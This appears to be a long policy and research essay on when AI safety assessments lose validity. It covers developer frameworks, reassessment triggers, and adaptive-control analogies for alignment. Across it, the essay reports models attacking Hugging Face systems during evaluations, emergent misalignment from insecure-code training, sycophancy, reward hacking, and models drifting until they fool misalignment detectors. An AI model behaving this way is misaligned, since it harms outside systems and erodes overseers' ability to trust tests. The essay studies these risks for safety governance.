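Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release. It also covers significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it, if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. It covers smaller updates if they bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability.

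This last condition does not cover losses of good behavior. OpenAI finished releasing the sycophantic GPT-4o update ten days after the date on this version of the framework. Flattery does not increase biological or cyber capability, so the policy probably would not have required a new assessment even if OpenAI had noticed the problem before the release.

The EU code is broader. Its signatories agree to update their risk report whenever they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their argument that the risk is acceptable. The code's examples include further training, new tools and changes in how people use the model. The developer still decides what is material. If it makes such a change deliberately, it has to finish the new assessment before offering the changed model in the EU.

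Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model generally becomes responsible for it as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Harmful fine-tuning needs far less. If the 6,000 examples of insecure code in the emergent misalignment study were 500 tokens each, training on them once would take about a millionth of the compute needed to reach the limit for a model originally trained on ten trillion tokens. The limit may be a reasonable way to decide which company bears a provider's legal duties, which is why the Commission chose it, but it is almost useless as a sign that a safety result has expired.

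SB 53 requires a new public report when a developer deploys a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model. The developer explains in its own framework how it decides what counts as substantial.

A company that builds on another firm's model may not learn when that model changes. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that suppliers can update their models without notice, so the system's owner can't assume that the assessed configuration has stayed the same. A government department that uses such a model to evaluate tenders could ask for a fixed version or a warning before updates. Otherwise it might not know that a reassessment is due, even if its own rules require one.

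### Who decides that a model has crossed a threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

Anthropic defines the doubling with an example. If computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a year, their combined effect grows ninefold, and doubling the rate of progress would raise that to about 81-fold. Over three months, the two rates produce 1.7-fold and 3-fold growth. The uncertainty in a single model's score can be as large as the difference between these two figures, as it was for Claude Opus 5.5 in Jaffe and Sherburn's study. A developer could therefore need several measurements over several months to recognize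 a doubling that had already happened.

Outside reviewers may also interpret the evidence differently from the developer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15 were low. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data, so a lack of access doesn't explain the disagreement.

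An external review is mandatory when a Risk Report covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed its automated research threshold and the report's public version omits important information. Anthropic's governing trust can request a review in other cases.

In February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed an earlier version of the threshold was becoming more difficult and more subjective than it would like. It had committed to writing a report on sabotage risks for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not that model crossed the threshold. That seems sensible, because when a threshold is hard to measure, a developer can do the extra work early and avoid months of argument about whether it is required.

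OpenAI also began strengthening safeguards when it had only preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described that evidence in August 2026. Two weeks later, after further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet the threshold.

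A new assessment doesn't necessarily lead to a pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Since February 2026 the policy has separated what Anthropic will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to the second part alone because, if careful developers stop, the least careful ones will set the pace. But it promises to delay a highly capable model as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision on a Risk Report, and the board and trust must also approve it if the case rests heavily on competitors' risks.

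### Drift, incidents and new findings

Rules about measured drift are the least developed. Neither Anthropic's policy nor SB 53 specifies how much a model's behavior can change before it needs a new assessment. The EU code covers material changes in a model's tendencies but gives no numerical threshold. A developer could set one, such as the ceiling of 3% harmful compliance suggested earlier for the release gate.

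Anthropic promises to keep its safeguard practices in line with what a Risk Report describes, or to track noteworthy deviations and report them, generally in a later Risk Report. These disclosures would reveal that a safeguard had weakened, though possibly months afterwards.

The laws mainly require developers to report incidents. Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Reporting an incident to the state is much less work than finding out which old test results are now wrong. Anthropic's rules for analyses between Risk Reports don't mention incidents. The EU code comes closer to requiring reassessment, because its reasons to update a risk report include serious incidents and near misses, even those involving a similar model from another developer.

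Incidents at other companies should count as reasons to redo an assessment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in the summer of 2026, and that Anthropic announced only afterward that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. OpenAI's incident had revealed a weakness in a kind of test that other companies also used.

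Beyond repeating the test, OpenAI paused two weeks of reinforcement learning intended for deployment and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. Many workloads related to Astra and cybersecurity stayed paused until they could meet a tougher security standard. OpenAI also decided to rewrite the Preparedness Framework. An incident can therefore discredit both an assessment and the rules for deciding when to redo it.

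### Safety cases that change with the system

Some researchers propose keeping the safety case permanently up to date instead of waiting for a trigger and then starting again. In 2024 Cârlan and colleagues described a dynamic safety case, in which software connects claims to measurements and identifies the parts of the argument that a new result puts in doubt. Lee and colleagues build on this idea. One of their four reusable patterns, "continuous evolution", is for managing updates and redeployment. They also propose a validator that regulators or accredited reviewers would use to check the evidence, and a registry where oversight bodies could compare successive versions.

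If a safety case claims that a model refuses 95% of harmful requests, a program can mark the claim as doubtful on the day the measured rate falls to 93%, even if people forget to recheck it. The program can't do that for a property nobody measures, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy in April 2025.

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) specifies an Evidence Validity Register, which lists, for each piece of evidence, the exact configuration behind it, a review date and, where needed, an expiry date. Permission to operate the system can't extend past the expiry date of any evidence the permission depends on.

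Each entry also lists the components the evidence depends on and how strongly it depends on each. A table gives the default response when a component changes.

| Size of the change | If the component is critical to the evidence | If it is relevant | If it is peripheral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Review | None | None |
| Minor change | Retest | Review | None |
| Major change | Evidence becomes invalid | Retest | Review |

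"Review" means a person confirms that the evidence still applies. "Retest" means the evidence cannot support new decisions until someone repeats the test, although it can still support the existing permission until a set deadline. If evidence becomes invalid, the claim it supported returns to "unresolved", which R-BED does not treat as safe.

Suppose an agent issues refunds, and a check on the company's server rejects any above a limit. The check works the same way whichever model requests the refund, so the evidence for it can remain valid when the model changes. A test of whether the agent explains refunds honestly depends on the model, so its result becomes invalid after that change. With the register, no one has to repeat the earlier reasoning about inherited evidence at every update.

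The rules are weakest where they depend on the size of a change. The same kind of fine-tuning can affect two models very differently, so a developer can't reliably label a weight update "minor" before testing it. For claims about behavior, it would be safer to treat any weight change as major. Small updates also add up. If the register lists the model as only "relevant" to the evidence about harmful compliance, the ten small updates in the release-gate example could all pass as patches without prompting a review. Srivastava acknowledges that the rules don't account for this accumulation and advises organizations to set a limit on the total.

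The register can also mislead when a developer forgets to list a dependency. If an entry lists no dependencies, any change larger than a patch requires a retest. But if it lists the prompt and omits the agent's memory, a change to the memory appears harmless. Srivastava says that nobody has tested whether the register improves decisions, and that the default responses are illustrative. The register is still a useful answer to the complaint about DeepMind's case, because it requires a developer to write down a configuration and an end date.

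### Assessment before release, by people inside the company

An assessment at release comes too late for harm that a model causes during development. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, did so during an evaluation, before the question of selling the model to the public had come up. The EU code therefore asks developers to run lighter tests at points they choose during development, defined by time, training compute or stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* outlines a similar sequence, with sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and further protections against misuse and misalignment after release.

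Developers can monitor a model during training to see when an assessment is needed, but monitoring can't replace the assessment. It also adds computing overhead, which Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts at about 20% for OpenAI's new monitoring.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger. If so, a clean test result halfway through training may reveal little about the finished model. One of the report's supporting claims also draws on experience with earlier Anthropic models, and a sudden change would weaken that evidence too.

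Outside evaluators can now follow some of this work from inside the companies. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They work within an agreed scope and publish their findings independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

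A written trigger works only if somebody notices the event and admits that it counts, and the person best placed to notice is often an employee with a deadline. Embedded evaluators could solve this problem, because an outsider who can see internal models and talk to staff may notice when a significant update has been labeled minor. The contrast between the two published reviews supports this. METR had unpublished data and could question a specific judgment about a specific group of models, while DeepMind's reviewers worked mostly from public documents and had to ask what the assessed system was.

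The evaluators' access still depends largely on the companies. An evaluator assigned to assess alignment may never examine a change that matters for cybersecurity, and a publication delay can last until the model is no longer in use. Neither arrangement gives the evaluators power to stop a deployment.

### Amodei's waiting period

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive suggested five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). One is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve their successors. After training a significantly more capable model, a developer would have to wait "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" before using it to enhance the capabilities of future models. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer.

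Amodei also wants companies to complete a risk assessment each time they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally. The government could block a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Anthropic began with a more limited wait. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving future models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

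Critics mostly judged the wait by how much it would slow AI progress.

| Wait | Modeled effect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | Superintelligence arrives 126 days later | Gould and Bostock |
| 14 days | Superintelligence arrives 37 days later | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90 days | Full automation of AI research about 2 months later; of nearly all white-collar work, 3.5–5 months later | Lifland |
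| 14 days | The same two milestones about 2 and 4 weeks later | Lifland |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, explain that researchers would continue during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, finds waiting periods promising but wants longer ones, and would prefer a pause in AI research and development while governments negotiate an international slowdown. Both analyses use takeoff models from the AI Futures Project, so their rough agreement isn't independent confirmation. Lifland describes the assumptions as generous, with the wait starting in January 2027 and applying to every incremental improvement.

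Others objected to the whole approach. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts Amodei's premise that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks acceptably small. Amodei considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

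The total delay matters less for keeping assessments valid than whether an assessment fits inside the wait. A 60-day wait would leave 18 days after a six-week assessment to act on the results. A 14-day wait would end before that assessment was half finished, and before the end of the 30 days that Anthropic gives outside reviewers to comment on a Risk Report. The review of DeepMind's case took roughly 78 person-days, so six people working full time would need about 13 working days, slightly more than a 14-day wait contains.

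The 14-day commitment also has two gaps. The wait has a fixed length, so it can end before the assessment is complete, unless another rule prevents it. And the commitment restricts only research on more capable models, so during those two weeks Anthropic could still use the new model for other internal work, including cybersecurity tests of the kind that went wrong in the summer. The wait is therefore most useful for preventing a model that nobody has properly examined from helping to shape its successor.

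### The price of frequent assessments

A stricter timetable can produce worse assessments. Anthropic originally had to repeat its evaluations every three months. In 2024 it finished one round three days late and reported that the extra time had helped its teams draw out more of the model's abilities. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Anthropic was justifying a change that relaxed its own rule, but its reasoning fits the evidence on hidden abilities, which shows that testers who make only a weak effort to draw out an ability can't tell whether the model lacks it.

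A simple calculation shows how the costs balance. Let each assessment cost $C$, let serious problems appear at a rate of $\lambda$ per month, and let each problem cost $L$ for every month that nobody finds it. With an interval of $\tau$ months between assessments, a problem goes unnoticed for $\tau/2$ on average, so the total cost per month is

$$\frac{C}{\tau} + \frac{\lambda L\tau}{2}, \qquad\text{which is lowest at}\qquad \tau = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{\lambda L}}.$$

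If an assessment costs \$2 million, problems appear in 5% of months and each costs \$10 million a month until it is found, the best interval is about 2.8 months. The best interval is proportional to the square root of the assessment's cost, so an assessment that costs a quarter as much should be done twice as often, as long as it still finds the same problems. The formula doesn't apply to catastrophes, because finding an irreversible harm after six weeks is hardly better than finding it after twelve.

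Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If an assessment includes 20 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm per assessment. Staff who investigate a false alarm every month may take a real one less seriously.

Most developers will need to run quick tests on every version and full assessments when something triggers them. Cursor can release a new version of its coding model every five hours, so it has no other practical choice. Some of the quick tests should be able to trigger a full assessment, at limits the developer sets beforehand. Otherwise, the developer will have to decide under pressure whether a bad result is bad enough to require one.

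### Which failures each trigger can catch

Reassessing a model when it crosses a capability threshold is useful when capabilities rise quickly, but almost irrelevant when the model is slowly becoming less cautious without becoming more capable. Requiring reassessment whenever the system changes covers a new version or tool from the first day, provided someone declares it. Tracking drift in the model's behavior can reveal gradual learning between releases, but only in the behavior someone chose to measure.

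Poor excitation, in which the tests never exercise the behavior that matters, is the hardest problem to catch. Repeating the same prompts every six months, or after every update, produces the same reassuring results. Of the five triggers, only an incident or a new finding directly exposes a gap in the tests, and an incident does so after something has already gone wrong. A schedule helps if it requires testers to add new prompts and methods each time, but none of the timetables described here guarantees that they will.

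| Trigger | Parameter drift | Unmodeled behavior | Poor excitation | Fast change | Changed configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Yes, if testers compare with the last fully assessed version | Only with broader tests | Only with new tests | Only if the interval is short enough | Late |
| Change to the system | At releases, but not during learning in use | Prompts a test, which may look in the wrong place | No | Yes, if assessors can keep up | Yes, if someone declares the change |
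| Capability threshold | No | Rarely | No, and weak tests can hide a crossing | Yes, with a large enough margin | Only if the tests include the new tools |
| Measured drift | Yes, in whatever is measured | Only if it affects a measured behavior | No | Yes, if measurements are frequent | Often, but after the change |
| Incident or new finding | Late | Yes, often after harm | Yes, often after harm | Late | Late |

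## How far the comparison with adaptive control holds

Parameter drift, unmodeled behavior and poor excitation are control engineers' terms, and applying them to AI models assumes that the two kinds of system fail in similar ways. The case for treating safety guarantees alike in both fields has four steps:

1. A safety guarantee depends on conditions.
2. Learning can change whether those conditions hold.
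3. Good performance in ordinary use doesn't reliably reveal the change.
4. Someone therefore has to renew the guarantee when the system changes.

### The four steps for proofs and for tests

Proofs and tests both depend on conditions. If one assumption of a proof is false, the proof establishes nothing about the case at hand, unless someone has also shown that the result tolerates small errors. A test result usually weakens more gradually. For example, if a model fails on fewer than 0.1% of prompts and 2% of its traffic then shifts to an untested kind of prompt, its overall failure rate stays below 2.1% even if it fails on all of the new prompts. But nobody has a complete list of a test's conditions, so a tester may not know that one of them has changed.

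Learning weakens safety proofs less than the argument suggests. The Lyapunov proof for the car covers every value its gains pass through, so adaptation alone can't invalidate it. The guarantee can fail when the engineer's model omits something that matters only at certain gains, as in the Rohrs example. Some newer controllers also change their model of the plant without losing their guarantee. *Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees* (2026) describes one whose proof requires a limit on how fast the model learns.

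Test results have no such protection. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that models trained only on examples of behavior appropriate to its setting carried that behavior into settings where it was wrong. Their misalignment rates rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1% on questions about gender equality, and from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2% on privacy. On physical safety, the Llama models' rates changed by at most 6.3 points, though they were already fairly high. A developer could approve every example in such a dataset and still not know whether an earlier safety score applied.

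The amount of training matters too. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that some models trained on insecure code were still aligned if training stopped after they had made 75–87% of their progress on the task. So learning doesn't always break the conditions behind a test result.

The claim that performance hides the change has a simple mathematical basis in adaptive control. Gaudio and colleagues explain that the adaptive law scales parameter updates by the output error, so learning stops when that error reaches zero, even if the parameters are still far from correct. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot that holds one pose successfully while learning almost nothing about how its joints affect one another in motion.

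For language models, the evidence is experimental. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned from training on insecure code. Researchers then trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Its misalignment almost vanished on the eight standard questions, but remained substantial on two of them when the system prompt was about coding. By contrast, users and OpenAI noticed the sycophantic GPT-4o update within days. Only some changes show up in ordinary performance, and it is hard to know in advance whether those from a given update will.

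An engineer who has proved that every permitted change is safe doesn't have to renew the proof after each change. Developers who rely on tests usually have to repeat them, and because performance may look normal after a change, they need a record of changes to know when to retest.

### What carries over as mathematics

The closest link between the fields is the learning rule itself. Suppose a system predicts an output $\theta^\top\phi$ from inputs $\phi$, and the correct parameters are $\theta^*$. Its error is $e = (\theta-\theta^*)^\top\phi$, and gradient descent on $\tfrac12e^2$ gives

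$$\dot\theta = -\gamma\,\phi\,e.$$

This is both a standard adaptive law and a continuous-time version of how machine learning systems train. Let $V = \|\theta-\theta^*\|^2/(2\gamma)$. Then $\dot V = -e^2$, so

$$\int_0^\infty e^2\,dt \le V(0).$$

If $\gamma = 1$ and the parameters start at a distance of 2 from the correct ones, the total squared error cannot exceed 2, whatever inputs arrive and however long the system runs. Gaudio and colleagues use this argument to derive a constant bound on regret, the extra loss from learning compared with using the best fixed parameters from the start. This improves on the standard bound in machine learning, which grows like $\sqrt T$ over $T$ steps.

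But the argument requires a single $\theta^*$ that fits all the data exactly, and none exists for a language model trained on ratings from people who disagree with one another.

The same rule also works when the error first passes through a dynamic system, but only if that system's phase shift stays within 90 degrees. Rohrs and colleagues challenged this assumption. When a model trains on a fixed dataset, its outputs don't affect the data, so the instability they described has no direct counterpart there. A feedback loop appears once a model's outputs influence its training data, as they did with Cursor's Composer.

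Reinforcement learning, which trains a system to collect as much reward as possible, has a different link to stability proofs. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* shows that for some problems the lowest possible future cost is itself a Lyapunov function. In the system $s_{t+1} = s_t + a_t$, for example, where each step costs $s_t^2 + a_t^2$, the best action is $a_t = -0.618\,s_t$, which gives a total future cost of $1.618\,s_t^2$. Each step reduces that total by exactly that step's cost, so the best controller is also provably stable.

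Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, however, and an optimal controller can then be unstable. Let $s_{t+1} = 1.2\,s_t + a_t$, let the penalty at each step be $s_t^2 + 10a_t^2$, and let each step count half as much as the one before. The best action is now $a_t = -0.144\,s_t$, which leaves the state growing by 5.6% per step without limit. This controller is unstable even though it is optimal for the stated goal, so a high reward doesn't prove stability, even when the training has worked perfectly.

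Other ideas carry over only in part. Annaswamy and Fradkov liken Feldbaum's balance between probing and caution to the balance between exploration and exploitation in machine learning. Adding random inputs makes a linear system's data informative, but Gaudio and colleagues note that this guarantees persistent excitation only in the limit of infinite data. With finite data, the proofs allow some probability of failure.

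| Adaptive control | Machine learning | What carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient adaptive law | Gradient descent | The mathematics, exactly for linear models |
| Leakage and projection | Weight penalties and projected gradient descent | The formulas, though usually for another purpose |
| Lyapunov function | Value function | The mathematics for some problems without discounting |
| Persistent excitation | Exploration, or varied test prompts | The mathematics for linear systems, an analogy for language models |
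| Unmodeled dynamics | Failure on unfamiliar data | An analogy |
| Bursting | A sudden failure after a long clean record | An analogy |

Ideas have also moved from control to machine learning. Many accelerated training methods, which use momentum from earlier steps, can become inadequate when the inputs change over time. Gaudio and colleagues describe an accelerated rule from adaptive control that provably stays stable with such inputs.

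### If there is no theorem, what expires?

A skeptic could object that adaptive control theorems start from an equation with a few unknown numbers, and that nobody has such an equation for a language model and its users. On this view, no stability theorem ever applied to the model, so none can expire, and "expiry" is just a technical-sounding word for test results getting old.

The objection is right that the stability calculations don't carry over, but its claim about equations is less accurate. Developers know every weight in their models and exactly how those weights produce an output. *When control meets large language models* (2026) describes researchers who treat language models as dynamical systems and ask whether inputs can steer their internal states and whether outputs reveal those states. However, developers lack a precise definition of a safe answer and a method of proof that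 works at this scale. According to *Online Active Learning Architecture for Safety-Critical Control Systems* (2026), strict proofs for adaptive systems are normally possible only with a limited number of variables.

There are also cases with both a language model and a theorem. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) covers models that help to control physical machines, and treats the model's error as a bounded disturbance. Take the plant from the drift example with the command $u = -3x + w$, where $w$ is a correction from a language model. If the outside disturbance never exceeds 1, $w$ never exceeds $W$, and the actuator is strong enough, then

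$$\dot x = -2x + d + w,$$

and the error $x$ eventually settles within $(1+W)/2$. With $W = 1$ that limit is 1. If fine-tuning raises the model's largest correction to 3, the limit becomes 2. The theorem is as true as before, but the safety claim built on $W = 1$ has expired, and only a new test or an enforced limit on $w$ can replace it.

A claim can still have a stated scope where no theorem exists. For example, "This version refused 95% of these prompts" remains true of the version tested, but it is no longer a guarantee about the product once the company installs another version.

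### Frozen models and slow loops

Another objection is that drift and bursting both need ongoing adaptation, and most deployed language models don't update their weights. If a company tests a release and then freezes it, the weights can't drift, and repeating the same test every month would mostly waste money.

This is correct for a single release in an unchanged configuration, but it doesn't protect the release from changes in its surroundings. An experiment in *Safe and Efficient Model-free Adaptive Control via Bayesian Optimization* (2021) shows how old safety evidence can mislead after such a change. Researchers stopped giving a tuning algorithm information about changes in operating conditions. The algorithm still worked when the task became easier, but after another change it tried some settings that broke the safety or performance limits, because it had earlier accepted similar ones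 as safe.

A developer who collects user feedback, trains a new version and releases it is also running an adaptive loop, though a slow one. The loop moves in steps, so the developer can test between them. The objection is much weaker if models start learning in use. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) argues that most current alignment methods assume a stationary model that developers can train for safety once. It proposes alignment methods that adapt along with the system. Those methods would add a second learning process, and engineers would have to determine whether the two were stable together.

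### Adaptive controllers that worked

The failures in adaptive control get more attention than the successes, but Åström thinks the field is now reasonably well understood. In 1973 researchers in Lund used a self-tuning controller on an ore crusher 1,400 km away in Kiruna, in northern Sweden, over a phone line with a homemade modem. Åström's slides sum up the approach as "Forget Physics!" The crusher's power rose from 170 to 200 kW. Other adaptive controllers ran a paper machine and steered tankers, and engineers have installed more than 100,000 controllers that tune themselves automatically. These successes may mean that the warnings from the 1980s are a poor guide to AI.

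The record does show that learning systems are not bound to fail. Even Anderson, who collected the failures, did not argue for abandoning the technology. But many of the successes relied on precautions. People supervised the ore crusher by phone, for example, and Åström noted in his reply to Rohrs and colleagues that several practical systems already used versions of the safeguards he recommended.

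The 100,000 automatic tuners are even less like continual learning. Such a tuner typically makes the process oscillate briefly, calculates new gains from the oscillation and then holds them fixed until someone starts another tuning run. This is similar to training a model, testing it and freezing it. The most widespread success on Åström's list therefore supports requiring a new check for each change.

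### Alignment as a feedback problem

Few writers have applied adaptive control directly to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. More draw on neighboring parts of control theory. Perrier (2025) argues in *Out of Control* that optimal control should be central to alignment research. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) starts from cybernetics, an older study of feedback in machines and organisms. It describes training from human feedback as one controller regulating another, limited mainly by the reward model's accuracy and coverage. It also warns that an agent can become misaligned if its record of the goal drifts during a long task, even if its values are fine.

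Beren Millidge's post *Maintaining Alignment During RSI As A Feedback Control Problem* (2025) is the most direct attempt at this comparison. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement. Millidge compares giving an AI perfect values at the start to reaching Mars by launching a rocket at exactly the right angle. Tiny errors would make the rocket miss by millions of kilometers, so real spacecraft measure and correct their course. For AI, evaluations and interpretability tools would serve as the sensors, and further training or direct edits to the model would provide the corrections. Developers would pause after each round of self-improvement to reduce the delay between an error and its correction.

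The pause is a good suggestion because delayed feedback can make a reasonable correction destabilizing. Millidge is more optimistic about feedback in general. He argues that a system that starts in a sensible state can stay there almost by induction, because control keeps it near a point where simple models work. The Rohrs example from adaptive control gives a reason to doubt this, since the output seemed to settle while the gain moved slowly towards instability. His argument holds only if the sensors detect every kind of deviation that matters.

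One commenter on *Maintaining Alignment during RSI as a Feedback Control Problem* called control theory "a framework at best", because nobody knows the equivalent of physics for self-improvement. Another pointed out that a controller is only as good as the feedback it gets, and argued that if developers could measure alignment reliably, they could simply train the weights towards the target. A third warned that a model might change suddenly when it crosses a capability threshold, which would make extrapolation from earlier trends misleading.

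### Whether values correct themselves

Some researchers expect an AI that starts out nearly aligned to become more aligned over time. Paul Christiano argues this for corrigible agents, which cooperate with attempts to correct them. *A broad basin of attraction around human values* recounts that Christiano accepts that an ordinary agent with distorted preferences may pass the distortion on to its successors. But a corrigible agent would want its successors to share its overseer's preferences, even if it understood them imperfectly. Many imperfect starting points would then lead to the same good result. Max Harms makes a similar argument, and Millidge writes that "a well-aligned AI wants to maintain its alignment".

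Jeremy Gillen disagrees in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*. He gives the example of a cargo ship that its builders can test only on a lake. They can repair every leak they find without learning whether the ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Gillen expects AI developers to fix the visible problems quickly and then run out of evidence. The AI's help may not be enough, because the AI would also have to guess how it will change under new conditions.

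Suppose every update adds a random error of typical size 1 to each of two properties of a model. Developers can measure only one of them, and they remove half of its existing error before each update, so its error settles at a typical size of about 1.15. If nothing corrects the other property, its typical error is 10 after 100 updates and keeps growing. Christiano hopes the model will correct this second error itself, while Gillen doubts that the model can detect it.

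Several experiments are relevant here, though none tests a highly capable corrigible agent. The closest may be those on consistency training, which teaches a model to give similar answers to related inputs with little outside labeling. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested seven such methods on 108 models that researchers had deliberately made to misbehave. The training generally reduced reward hacking (earning reward without doing the intended task) and emergent misalignment, but it increased sycophancy.

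Training on good examples from outside can restore good behavior, but it may leave traces of the misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, researchers took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and retrained it on correct health data. An internal feature linked to a toxic persona weakened but did not return to its original level.

Other work suggests that further training pulls a model back towards its state before safety training. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that, from about layer 30 onwards, the internal representations of a narrowly fine-tuned model moved closer to those of the base model. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives a "rebound force" that makes both strong alignment and strong misalignment easier to reverse. This pull resembles leakage in a controller, and leakage is only as safe as the values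 it pulls the controller towards. NASA's rocket controller returns to gains that engineers have tested, but a base model has usually had no safety training.

One remedy would be to put good values into the base model. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites research by Ji and colleagues in which further fine-tuning quickly erased behavior learned through fine-tuning, while behavior learned in the original training was far more robust. But *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that when four models were fine-tuned on three harmful datasets, all four became misaligned, including one whose original training had emphasized well-behaved AI.

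*Will AI systems drift into misalignment*, by Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, also provides evidence against steady drift. It examines the hypothesis that enough modifications will make an aligned system misaligned, even if developers keep selecting for alignment with fixed, unreliable measures. In one of its simulations, developers keep removing the agents they catch drifting, so the survivors drift more and more slowly. If the chance of drifting in round $n$ is about $1/(cn)$ for some constant $c$, the expected losses are about the same between rounds 10 and 100 as between rounds 100 and 1,000.

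Their other toy model is less reassuring. Each correction makes the model more aligned but also makes the misalignment detector slightly less reliable, until a badly misaligned model scores well on the detector. Adding a penalty for distorting the detector prevented this. In a small experiment with real models, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model barely drifted, while GPT-4o mini became more misaligned and then less so. Clymer and colleagues guess that the hypothesis will prove either inaccurate or unproblematic.

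That seems a fair reading for current models, which are not all becoming more misaligned. But the experiments don't show that models reliably move towards good behavior either, so a developer who skips a test because the model should have corrected itself would be doing so without good evidence.

### What AI developers can do that pilots can't

AI developers have practical advantages that most control engineers lack, because they can freeze a model, copy it and go back to an earlier version. Engineers cannot return an aircraft in flight to the state it was in ten minutes earlier. Gaudio and colleagues suggest that machine learning researchers have worried less about stability partly because a failed training run on a computer does little harm compared with a crash. That reasoning fails when models in training or testing can act on outside systems, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

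Rollback has limits too, since it can't recall weights that people have downloaded or reverse an agent's payments.

Other differences make the AI developer's job harder. A control engineer usually knows how a plant would behave for any given parameters but doesn't know their values, whereas an AI developer knows billions of parameter values exactly but can't work out what behavior they imply. Growing oscillations are clearly unacceptable, but reasonable people disagree about which medical or security questions a model should answer, and a hospital may want different limits from a school. The developer therefore has no agreed set of safe models within which to keep an update. Evaluation awareness is another problem that control engineers don't have.

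Freezing a copy of the system helps most with drift and fast change, because testers then have a fixed reference and as much time as they need. It helps much less with situations nobody thought to test.
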